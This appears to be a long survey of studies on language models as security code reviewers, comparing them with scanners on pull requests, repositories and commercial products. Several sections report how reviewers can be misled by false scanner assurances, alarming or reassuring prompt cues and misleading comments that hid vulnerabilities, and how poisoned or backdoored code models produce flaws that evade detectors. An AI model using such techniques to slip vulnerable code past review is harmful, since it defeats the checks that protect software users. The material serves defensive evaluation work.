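### Files that passed Bandit and Semgrep

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked only at code that scanners had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three public collections of security-sensitive code, one of which consists of vulnerable code written by language models. The scanners flagged 701 files and passed 654.

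An agent based on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then reviewed those 654 files. It could search the web and had to read the official CWE definition before reporting a weakness. It reviewed each file five times, and a finding counted only if it appeared in at least three reviews. The agent reported 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 files.

A second agent tried to exploit each one by writing an attack and running it in an isolated container. It confirmed or partly confirmed a vulnerability in 95 files, about one in seven of those that had passed both scanners. The types it often confirmed included weak random number generators and weak password hashing, which neither scanner had flagged anywhere in the collection.

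This is better evidence than a verdict alone, because it is based on what the code did when it ran. If every confirmation is correct, the reviewer's precision (the share of flagged files that were vulnerable) was at least 40%. It could be higher, since an agent can fail to exploit a real flaw.

But the same small model both reported the flaws and wrote the attacks meant to confirm them. A mistake about a weakness may therefore lead to a false report and then to an attack that appears to confirm it. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

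The share of possible vulnerabilities that the second agent confirmed also varied by collection, from 33.7% in RedCode and 28.6% in the model-written collection to 5.4% in SecurityEval. RedCode contains risky scripts meant to test whether coding agents will run them. Running such a script may show that it does something dangerous without showing that an attacker could misuse it. The model-written collection is more relevant here, although its files are deliberately vulnerable and did not come from an assistant helping a programmer.

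The study does not give the reviewer's recall, because nobody knows how many of the 654 files were vulnerable. It does not give the scanners' recall either. The study excluded a file if either scanner reported anything, even a false alarm or a minor problem next to a serious one that both had missed. The 95 files therefore show that the reviewer catches some vulnerabilities the scanners miss, but not what share.

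### Poisoned code

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether code was vulnerable. To check how far they could trust its judgments, they had two people from outside the team label 100 Python snippets that GPT-4o had written under a poisoning attack. Both labellers had experience analysing vulnerabilities, and they discussed any disagreements. The published rates imply that 52 snippets were vulnerable and 48 were safe.

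| Tool | Flaws found, of 52 | Recall | False alarms, of 48 | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 71.2% | 11 | 22.9% | 77% |
| Bandit | 11 | 21.2% | 3 | 6.2% | 79% |

The counts and precision were calculated from the published rates. Bandit found 11 flaws and missed 41. DeepSeek-R1 caught between 26 and 37 of the flaws Bandit missed, depending on how many of Bandit's 11 it also caught. The model flagged vulnerable snippets about three times as often as safe ones, so a high flag rate alone does not explain the result.

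The judge disagreed with the human labels on 26 of the 100 snippets, and Bandit disagreed on 44. The judge's 26 disagreements are too many to support the team's conclusion that it comes close to human-level analysis.

DeepSeek-R1's recall here exceeds its false positive rate by 48 points, compared with about 13 points on the pooled C and C++ pairs. Most of the difference probably comes from this task being easier, as it did with the unpaired functions Dahiya and colleagues used.

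The sample is small and may not represent the rest of the experiment. The rates imply that the judge flagged 48 of the 100 snippets, but under the same attack settings it flagged only 29.5% of GPT-4o's code in the main results, a difference too large to be chance. Without any attack, it flagged 17.6% of GPT-4o's code, so its false positive rate there was at most 17.6%, unless it flags safe code more readily than vulnerable code. On the sample, the false positive rate was 22.9%. A false positive rate measured on one sample may therefore not apply to other code, even when the judge and the generator stay the same.

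Bandit is also only one scanner, and perhaps not the strongest. Semgrep found about six in ten poisoned samples in Improta's experiment, though that experiment used different code.

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, on vulnerable code that a poisoned open model had written. CodeShield found none of the flaws involving improper input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting, where a page runs a script supplied by an attacker. It found 74.1% of the flaws that let outside input reach a system command.

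CodeShield seems to have missed these flaws because it lacks effective rules for the three types, although the paper presents the misses as a sign of how stealthy the attack is. CodeShield's detection rates were almost the same for vulnerable code that the model wrote when nothing had activated the attack, at zero for the same three types and 73.8% for the fourth.

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to decide which code was vulnerable, so CodeQL had caught every flaw that CodeShield missed. They would not have counted a poisoned flaw that CodeQL could not detect. The result is a good reason not to rely on CodeShield alone, but it does not show that poisoned code escapes scanners in general. The study also did not test a model reviewer on the same code.

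*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) reports that attackers can disguise poisoned code so that both scanners and model-based detectors miss it.

### The results side by side

| Study | Code | Ground truth | Scanner recall | Reviewer recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 1,080 GPT-4o samples | human labels, one weakness type per sample | CodeQL 34%, Semgrep 54% | not measured | CodeQL about 11%, Semgrep about 32% |
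| Blain and Noiseux | 90 flawed files from five models | Z3 solver | CodeQL 0%, other scanners 2% | 79%, each model on its own code | not measured |
| Pourleyli and colleagues | 654 files that passed Bandit and Semgrep | attacks by the same model | not measured | not measured; 95 files confirmed | not measured |
| Li and colleagues | 100 GPT-4o snippets under attack | human labels | Bandit 21% | DeepSeek-R1 71% | Bandit 6%, DeepSeek-R1 23% |
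| Tran and colleagues | flawed code from a poisoned model | CodeQL | CodeShield 0% for three types, 74% for a fourth | not measured | not measured |

Only the test by Li and colleagues has a figure for both tools in every column. Its rates show roughly how results would change if a team switched from Bandit to the model judge, DeepSeek-R1. If 100 of a project's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, as in the earlier example, Bandit would find about 21 of them and raise about 620 false alarms, while DeepSeek-R1 would find about 71 and raise about 2,270. Each tool would raise around 30 false alarms for every flaw it found. A team that switched would find over three times as many flaws but have to read over three times as many alarms.

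A team could also run both tools and check anything that either one flags. On the 100 snippets, that would have caught 71% to 92% of the flaws, depending on how many of Bandit's 11 correct detections the judge also made. It would have flagged 23% to 29% of the safe snippets. Since Bandit adds at most three false alarms to the judge's 11, there is little reason to drop the scanner when adding a model reviewer.

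A newer model might improve on these figures, since Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 both did better than DeepSeek-R1 on the pooled function pairs.

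## How prompts, comments and scanner reports change a verdict

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave all 68 models the same prompt, so their study could not measure how much a verdict depends on wording. In practice, tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit also put a pull request's title and description into the prompt, and a team may add a scanner's output. Several experiments from 2026 keep the code fixed and change only this surrounding text. Adding one sentence changes some models' recall by 20 to 40 percentage points.

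### Authors, instructions and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, put a short cue in front of each function and compared the verdicts. They used PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, along with 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions from a dataset called CleanVul. Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version:

- **Author:** a principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero wrote the code, or a newly hired junior developer did.
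- **Consequences:** recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms, or missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach.
- **Earlier verdict:** an automated security analysis marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".
- **Checks:** the code passed or did not pass the security checks that run before a merge.

The table gives each model's recall on the C and C++ functions with the alarming version minus its recall with the reassuring one, in percentage points.

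| Model | Author | Consequences | Earlier verdict | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 36 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 20 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 26 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 30 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

The statement about consequences shifted every model's results in the expected direction. Most of the difference came from the reassuring version, which lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about breaches hardly changed recall. A reviewer told to avoid false alarms, as in some production prompts, is therefore likely to miss more flaws.

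The author's job title clearly affected the five open models but had little effect on the three commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely followed an earlier verdict, while GPT-5.2 flagged less code after reading that an analysis had marked it "VULNERABLE".

Most of these shifts are too large to be chance, since repeated runs typically varied by about 3 points. The paper reports an average susceptibility of 33.2% for task framing (the consequences cue and a second one described below), 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for authorship. These percentages are shifts divided by each model's recall with the neutral prompt, so models with low recall have more effect on the average. For example, a 20-point shift is about 61% of DeepSeek V3.1's neutral recall, while a 21-point shift is 24% of GPT-5.2's.

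The author cues moved recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as a possible division by zero, and by an average of 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

Higher recall after an alarming cue may only mean that the model flags more code overall, so the table also gives the false positive rate. The table shows how Llama 3.3 judged the 435 pairs, with counts calculated from the published rates. The last row shows a hypothetical reviewer that did improve.

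| Condition | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdict "SAFE" | 123 | 100 | 28.3% | 23.0% | 5.3 |
| Neutral prompt | 227 | 215 | 52.2% | 49.4% | 2.8 |
| Earlier verdict "VULNERABLE" | 301 | 294 | 69.2% | 67.6% | 1.6 |
| Imaginary better reviewer | 301 | 100 | 69.2% | 23.0% | 46.2 |

Changing the earlier verdict from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" led the model to find 178 more flaws, but also to flag 194 more fixed functions. It flagged code more readily but was no better at telling flawed and fixed versions apart. The imaginary reviewer finds the same 301 flaws without any additional false alarms.

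Across all models and cues, each extra percentage point of recall came with about one extra point in the false positive rate. For the three commercial models, no cue raised recall by more than it raised the false positive rate. With the neutral prompt, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% of vulnerable functions and 63% of fixed ones. When the prompt asked it to identify violations of secure coding guidelines, it flagged about 92% of both.

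New detections also often got the flaw wrong. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named a security expert as the author, and it identified the actual flaw in two of them.

The one-for-one pattern depends partly on the test. Even with the neutral prompt, no model's recall exceeded its false positive rate by more than about 12 points, and a reviewer that can barely tell two versions apart will tend to flag more of both. On easier code, where a reviewer already catches most faults, flagging more can do more harm because it mainly adds false alarms.

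### Models that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found this pattern on ordinary programming exercises. They tested whether models could judge if a program meets a written requirement, not whether it is secure. They collected over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and tried three prompts. The first called for only a yes-or-no verdict, the second added an explanation, and the third also called for a corrected program if the answer was no.

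The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of their three benchmarks.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 98% | 99% |
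| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 83% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 93% | 95% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every buggy program when asked only for a verdict, so also asking for an explanation and a fix could catch few more bugs. But the longer request almost tripled the share of correct HumanEval programs that the model rejected, and raised that share from 36% to 88% on MBPP, another benchmark. The other models changed less, and two of them rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs when asked for an explanation but no fix.

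This may be partly because the longest prompt has the model give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot inform the verdict. The prompt also asks for further work only if the answer is no, which may suggest that something is wrong with the program. By contrast, step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's pair results in JitVul.

The reason given for about half of the mistaken rejections was an error in the program's logic, often without an example that could be checked. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. A security reviewer makes a similar mistake when it rejects code because of hostile input that no caller can supply.

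The rates do not apply to security review, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. But security reviewers usually have to explain their findings and suggest fixes, so a team should measure false alarms with the full prompt it plans to use.

### Scanner reports that are right, wrong or absent

Unlike a bare verdict such as "SAFE", a scanner report can point to a particular line for the model to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether reviewers check a scanner's claims. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it and the protections it lacks.

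The main experiment used 187 PrimeVul pairs. Each prompt contained no notes, true notes or false notes. The false notes were either false assurances that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked, or false alarms that a fixed function lacked the check the fix had added. The function's code was enough to refute either claim.

Accurate notes from the analyser hardly helped. In the two models tested with the full notes, accuracy was 2 points higher than with no notes, which is within the margin of error. Notes limited to the operations that the fix touched added 4 to 6 points, which could also be chance.

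False notes had different effects depending on their direction. The table compares them with true notes about the same operations.

| Model | Flaws found: true notes | Flaws found: false assurance | Fixed functions cleared: true notes | Fixed functions cleared: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
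| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The false assurance led deepseek-chat to miss more flaws, while the false alarm led it to correctly clear more of the fixed functions. Its answers suggest why. After an alarm, it usually examined the operation in question, found the check and dismissed the note, but after an assurance it often repeated the claim without checking it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

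The model could have caught most of the false assurances. When a separate prompt asked it to check every claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. False assurances are still somewhat harder to refute than false alarms, because the reader has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists.

Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven more models, using a measure of how far false notes move verdicts towards their own claim:

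$$A = \big[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})\big]$$

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, $A$ would be zero. Across the seven models, the first bracket averaged +0.11 and the second −0.06. $A$ averaged 0.16 (the rounded bracket averages give 0.17), with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

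A model that already flags most functions can change more verdicts to "safe" than to "vulnerable", which alone could make $A$ positive. But this cannot explain the negative second bracket, where false alarms made the models flag fewer functions.

Bare verdicts had a different effect. After reading that an analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE", DeepSeek V3.1 flagged 39% of fixed functions, up from 28% with the neutral prompt. This is probably because a one-word verdict, unlike a named check, gives the model nothing specific to look for in the code.

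The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's recall by 11 points on the first set of pairs, but by 6 points on a later set, which could be chance. The experiment tested eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most ran without reasoning.

Leaving notes out of a prompt is different from telling the model that a scan found nothing. Shahriar and colleagues ran the closest test of a clean report by telling models that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks. Compared with the neutral prompt, this statement lowered recall in six of the eight models, by 2 to 23 points, and raised it slightly in the other two.

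*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found a much larger benefit from correct reports. Reviewers that received scanner findings as hints found 96.9% of flaws, including 47% of those they had missed without hints. But Thornton had confirmed in advance that scanners could detect every flaw in the test, and none of the samples was safe, so the result doesn't show what happens when a scanner is wrong.

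### Running the scanner before the model

These results support showing the model specific alarms in a pipeline that runs a scanner first. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations that Liu and Gao tested. However, the model may dismiss some real alarms, since deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true notes about missing protections when it had to check them.

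Clean reports are the bigger concern, because a model reviewer is most useful on the flaws that scanners miss. If the prompt includes a passing scan result, the model may clear the code for that reason and miss the same flaws as the scanner. The earlier estimate of how many flaws Bandit and DeepSeek-R1 would catch together assumes the model judges the code without seeing Bandit's report.

As a simple precaution, a pipeline can leave out any overall "passed" result and give the model only individual findings. Some analysers also report guarantees, for example that a value stays within a range. The pipeline should verify these before the model relies on them.

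Telling the model to be sceptical does not reliably counter false assurances. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's recall rose from 64% to 82%. On 192 other pairs, the same wording raised recall only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

A separate verification step worked better. One model call checked every note against the code, and the reviewer then saw which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's recall from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's recall rose by 6 points with false notes and fell by 5 points with true ones, but both changes could be due to chance. The step also doubles the number of model calls.

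### The dispute over misleading comments

Researchers disagree about how effectively people can mislead a reviewer with comments and other text around code. Thornton tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 vulnerable samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, with and without misleading comments. The share of flaws they found changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

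One hundred samples are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The statistical test considers only the samples on which a model's result changes. If the comments hid five flaws and revealed none, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 6.25\%$$

which is above the usual 5% limit. A model could therefore lose five flaws in every hundred without the test ever calling the loss significant. The more elaborate comments appeared on only 30 samples, which were also easier than the rest.

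The samples may also have hidden an effect of comments. Thornton wrote them all, and the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws without any comments. The cues in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* had less effect on flaws with recognisable patterns, so these samples may have been too easy to show much change. And because none of the code was safe, a reviewer that flagged everything would have seemed unaffected by comments. The three open models provide better evidence for Thornton's conclusion. They found only 53% to 72% of the flaws, which left room for a decline, yet none declined significantly.

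Two studies that Liu and Gao cite reached the opposite conclusion. In *Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) used misleading text to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review tools. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) evaded model reviewers with false claims in comments. These results do not directly contradict Thornton's, because Thornton used a fixed set of comments not adapted to any model. A strong model will probably still report an obvious injection flaw despite a misleading comment, but the 100 samples do not justify the same confidence about subtler flaws or a determined attacker.

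In Thornton's test, removing all comments before review made the weaker models miss more flaws, because ordinary comments explain what the code is for. Wu and Nita-Rotaru nevertheless found that separating code from comments the reviewer could not verify worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust them.

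## Reviewers tested on real pull requests and repositories

Most of the tests so far gave the reviewer a single function, but in practice a reviewer usually gets a pull request or a whole repository. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested agents on both, using vulnerabilities that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own production code. On pull requests, the best agent found about half the vulnerabilities and the worst found fewer than one in five.

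### How Airbnb's vulnerabilities became test cases

Some of the vulnerabilities came from a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, some from security firms that Airbnb hired to attack its systems, and the rest from Airbnb's own engineers. Each had a ticket linked to the pull request that fixed it. A confirmed flaw must be in the code just before its fix merges and gone just afterwards, so the fix shows which version to label as vulnerable.

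The pair built two sets of cases. For the first, a language model read the ticket and the fix, worked out which code the fix had removed or reversed, and searched the project's history for the pull request that introduced it. One author then checked each proposed pull request by hand. The pair dropped cases that no single pull request had caused, such as when one added vulnerable code behind a disabled feature flag and a later one enabled the flag. That left 40 cases. For each, the agent received the pull request's changes and could read the rest of the repository as it stood at the merge.

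The second set has 49 cases. It doesn't require identifying the change that introduced each flaw, because the agent searches the repository as it was just before the fix. A model first used the ticket's description to check that it could detect the flaw before the fix but not after it, and unclear cases were discarded. This filter may make the set easier, since it removes flaws that a model cannot recognise even when given a description.

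In both tests, the agents worked without the ticket or any indication of whether the code contained a known flaw. GPT-5.5 then judged their findings against the ticket.

Under the pull-request prompt, which Airbnb also uses in production, the agent must report only problems that the change introduces and prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. The repository prompt calls for a full audit, includes worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb, and starts the agent from a list of modified files. If those are the files that the fix later changed, as seems likely, the list is a strong hint about where to look.

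### Discovery rates

The table gives each model's results with the original prompts. The counts are calculated from the published rates, and the brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Model | Found in pull requests, of 40 | Rate | Found in repositories, of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1) | 30 | 61.2% (47.2–73.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0) | 35 | 71.4% (57.6–82.2) |
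| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 18 | 36.7% (24.7–50.7) |

The intervals are wide, and each figure comes from a single run. After the pair corrected for making seven comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests was statistically significant. Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.5 on repositories could easily be due to chance.

The judge adds more uncertainty. It returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's pull-request reviews but for only one from each of the other two models. If all seven had identified the flaw, Sonnet would have found 20 of 40, one fewer than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own way of describing a flaw. The researchers did not measure this bias or check the judge against human labels at scale.

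They also tried to improve the prompts by having a model read the records of missed cases and propose changes. GPT-5.5 then found two more flaws in pull requests, and Opus 4.7 found four more in repositories, raising its rate to 44.9%. Both gains could be due to chance, and they were measured on the same cases the model had used to revise the prompts. The paper says Opus rose from 18% on pull requests to 45% on repositories, but only the second figure includes the revised prompt. With the original prompts, Opus rose from 17.5% to 36.7%.

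All the code comes from one company, so the order of the models may differ elsewhere. The rates also measure only recall, not precision.

### What the agents did when they missed a flaw

The pair kept a trace of every run, recording each file the agent opened and each response it gave. Opus 4.7 used its tools fewer than five times in 21 of its 31 missed pull requests, and in 12 of the 40 cases overall it returned an empty report without opening any files. These empty reports were mostly on small changes, such as a one-line change to a parameter, a new feature flag or an edited configuration file. According to the paper, such changes are also where authorisation flaws most often slip in unnoticed.

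Sonnet 4.6 made about 25 tool calls per pull request but reported nothing in 74% of its misses. The researchers compared its traces with GPT-5.5's on flaws that only GPT-5.5 caught and found two kinds of failure. In some cases, Sonnet identified a risky pattern, found a plausible safeguard nearby and stopped without checking that the safeguard covered that code. In the Flask example, the equivalent mistake would be to see that a neighbouring route checks who owns a file and assume that `/report` does too.

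In other cases Sonnet flagged the problem but classed it as a matter of style. For example, both models reviewed code that let callers bypass a service's authorisation. Sonnet's review described the code as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5's review identified that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in.

The strict prompt may explain some of these failures to report, because it discourages an agent from reporting a suspicion it cannot confirm. The repository prompt required a wider search, and all three models made about twice as many tool calls or more. Few of the remaining misses happened because a model stopped early.

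On repositories, by contrast, Sonnet reported an average of five other problems when it missed the one in the ticket. In one case, the ticket described a web endpoint that disclosed private messages, and Sonnet reported eight findings about missing authorisation checks on five related endpoints in the same service. Nobody confirmed these findings, but some or all could be real.

GPT-5.5 sometimes moved on to neighbouring files that had nothing to do with security. In three cases, it also opened a file containing a well-known dangerous call and reported nothing. The call used the default constructor of SnakeYAML, a Java library that reads YAML files. In the vulnerable versions, a YAML file can make this constructor create any type of Java object, so an attacker who supplies the file can run code on the server. The safer alternative restricts which types the file can create. Sonnet searched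 for likely file names, opened the same files and flagged the call.

The pair suggest that GPT-5.5 had not learned a rule for this flaw. The model may instead have learned of the danger but failed to apply that knowledge, as Blain and Noiseux argued about generators. Asking it directly about the call would have helped distinguish these explanations.

All three models consistently missed four classes of flaw:

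- **Business logic and resource exhaustion:** code that breaks the application's own rules, or lets a user consume too much memory or computing time. The pair think the models and prompts focus too heavily on authorisation.
- **Vulnerable dependencies:** outside libraries with a published CVE. Finding these means looking up version numbers in a database, which the agents had no tool for.
- **Sensitive fields:** responses that include data Airbnb classifies as internal. The code does not show which fields those are.
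- **Long data flows:** input that passes through several services before it reaches a dangerous operation.

More careful reading would not be enough for the dependencies and the sensitive fields, because the necessary information is outside the code.

### A larger test on open-source changes

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, ran a similar test on 265 flaws from nine open-source C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They also traced each flaw from its fix back to the change that introduced it, but they confirmed most of the traces by running an attack. The attack had to fail before the change, succeed after it and fail again once the flaw was fixed. People decided the 48 cases that automatic checks could not settle.

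Each agent received the change, its commit message and the repository. A judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 credited a finding only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The third column below shows how often the first finding in an agent's report was the right one. The figures are ranges because the judge did not always record which finding it had credited.

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | First finding correct | Empty reports |
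|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78.1%) | 46–56% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 (76.2%) | 45–57% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (74.7%) | 50–58% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74.0%) | 47–55% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59.2%) | 41–48% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 (55.8%) | 44–46% | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 (55.5%) | 43–46% | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32.5%) | 20–27% | 53 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. Progress between generations is clearer here than on PrimeVul. With the same tools and reasoning effort, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found.

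These rates are higher than Airbnb's, and newer models are only one likely reason. Most of the agents had a prompt that asked for every plausible failure, while Airbnb's prompt called for restraint. Many of Airbnb's cases were also authorisation problems, which are closer to logic errors than to memory-safety flaws, and the agents found on average 52% of logic errors but 73% of memory-safety flaws. Recall also fell from 70% when understanding a flaw required only one file to 39% when it required five or more.

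In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One example is a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data. The change left a request's path pointing into memory that the program releases when the connection closes, so the program could later read memory it had already released. All eight agents reported a problem in that file. Four reported that the program never released the memory, and the three GPT agents classified the line as a logic bug. A programmer who investigated these warnings might find the real flaw, but might also fix the wrong problem and merge the change.

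The judge was again one of the models being tested, so the team checked for bias by repeating the judging with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The verdict changed on only seven of Opus 5.5's reviews, four in one direction and three in the other. Both judges are Anthropic models, so this check cannot rule out a preference for the company's style.

Yang and colleagues also had the agents review repaired versions of the changes. The judge never credited an agent with finding the old flaw in these versions, but it could give credit only if the flaw was still in the code. An agent that wrongly reported the repaired flaw would also have received a "no", so this result is not evidence of a low false positive rate.

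The number of findings is more informative. After the repair, the top four agents reported only 4% to 14% fewer problems. Some of the remaining findings could be real flaws that the repair didn't address, but the result fits the paired tests, where models often flagged the fixed function too. However, when an agent's only finding on the vulnerable change was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired change almost half the time, compared with about one in six times when that finding was wrong.

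### Tests of commercial review products

The instructions, tools and filters that a product adds to a model can raise or lower its recall. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 sol's recall fell from 55.8% as a plain agent to 47.5% inside OpenAI's Codex Security, while the estimated cost was about five times as high. Recall fell mainly because the product returned more empty reports, 72 instead of 41. The test did not measure false alarms, so it cannot show whether the product is worse than the plain agent or only more cautious.

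Defending Code, a security review system that Anthropic publishes as a reference design, raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the 260 cases it completed, at about ten times the median cost. The system found six flaws that none of the eight plain agents had found, but the six reports that included them each contained more than a dozen findings.

GitHub's Copilot identified no serious vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, in an early independent test. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested the public preview of early 2025 on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments across all seven, mostly about spelling or style. It reviewed 1,011 files from WebGoat, an application built to teach web security, and commented only on one typing error.

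Pull requests don't normally contain a thousand files, so that result may understate how well Copilot reviews ordinary changes. But Copilot also missed the flaws in test cases with only a few files. It was inconsistent too, making no comments on one JavaScript project at first and seven when asked to review it again. The test predates the dedicated security review that GitHub announced in July 2026, so its results don't apply to that feature.

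*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of current products. The researchers all work for Snyk, and they tested the scanner it sells, Snyk Code, against several agents. They used 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications, and had planted some of the vulnerabilities themselves with the help of a coding assistant. A finding usually counted only if it gave both the place where an attacker's input enters and the place where it does harm, each to within two lines.

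Snyk Code found 89 of the 108, and Claude Code's built-in security review, running Opus 5, found 85. The difference could be due to chance. Together they found 101, which supports the earlier conclusion that a team should keep its scanner when it adds a model. Snyk Code took eight minutes to check all 20 applications, while the comparable agents took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours.

Some of the agent's misses came from rules in the product. Claude Code's security review ignores flaws in which a crafted input makes a text pattern extremely slow to match. It reports two other classes, including open redirects like the example.com flaw described earlier, only when it is extremely confident. It found nine of the 20 flaws in these three classes. When the team replaced the built-in review with a general audit prompt, the same model, Opus 5, found 16, so the first result understates its ability to recognise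 these flaws.

The scoring rule also had a large effect. Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol found 34 flaws under the two-line rule, but it reported the right file for 80. Allowing ten lines added 37 matches, so half of its apparent misses were findings located slightly too far from the flaw. A programmer would probably have found many of those flaws from the report.

In another setup, Opus 5 had to run Snyk Code before giving its own report. It matched 80 flaws, nine fewer than the scanner alone. Opus 5 used less reasoning effort than in the main test, but it still left out some of the scanner's correct findings or reported them in the wrong place. This fits Liu and Gao's finding that a model can dismiss correct notes from an analyser.

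### Flaws that nobody had reported

Companies that search for new vulnerabilities report much greater success. According to Anthropic's own figures in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its Mythos Preview model and about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks. The company also says the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

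Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, have checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, a precision of 90.6%, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. This is strong evidence that most of the findings it rated high or critical are real. The results don't measure recall or the precision of lower-rated findings.

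*Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that agents used by Mandiant, Google's security company, found over 100 verified serious flaws in two days while Mandiant was investigating stolen code. Over ten months, the same system produced tens of thousands of findings, and 12 flaws have received CVE numbers. The agents challenge each other's findings, and a consultant then reproduces each one that survives. The verified total therefore measures the combined work of agents and consultants, and a model reviewing pull requests on its own would not have that help.

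A model can find many real flaws and still have low recall, and the count alone can't reveal this because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. Anthropic's scan produced at most 23 possible vulnerabilities per project on average. If the average project had 25 flaws, the model might have found nearly all of them, but if it had 200, the model missed almost nine in ten.

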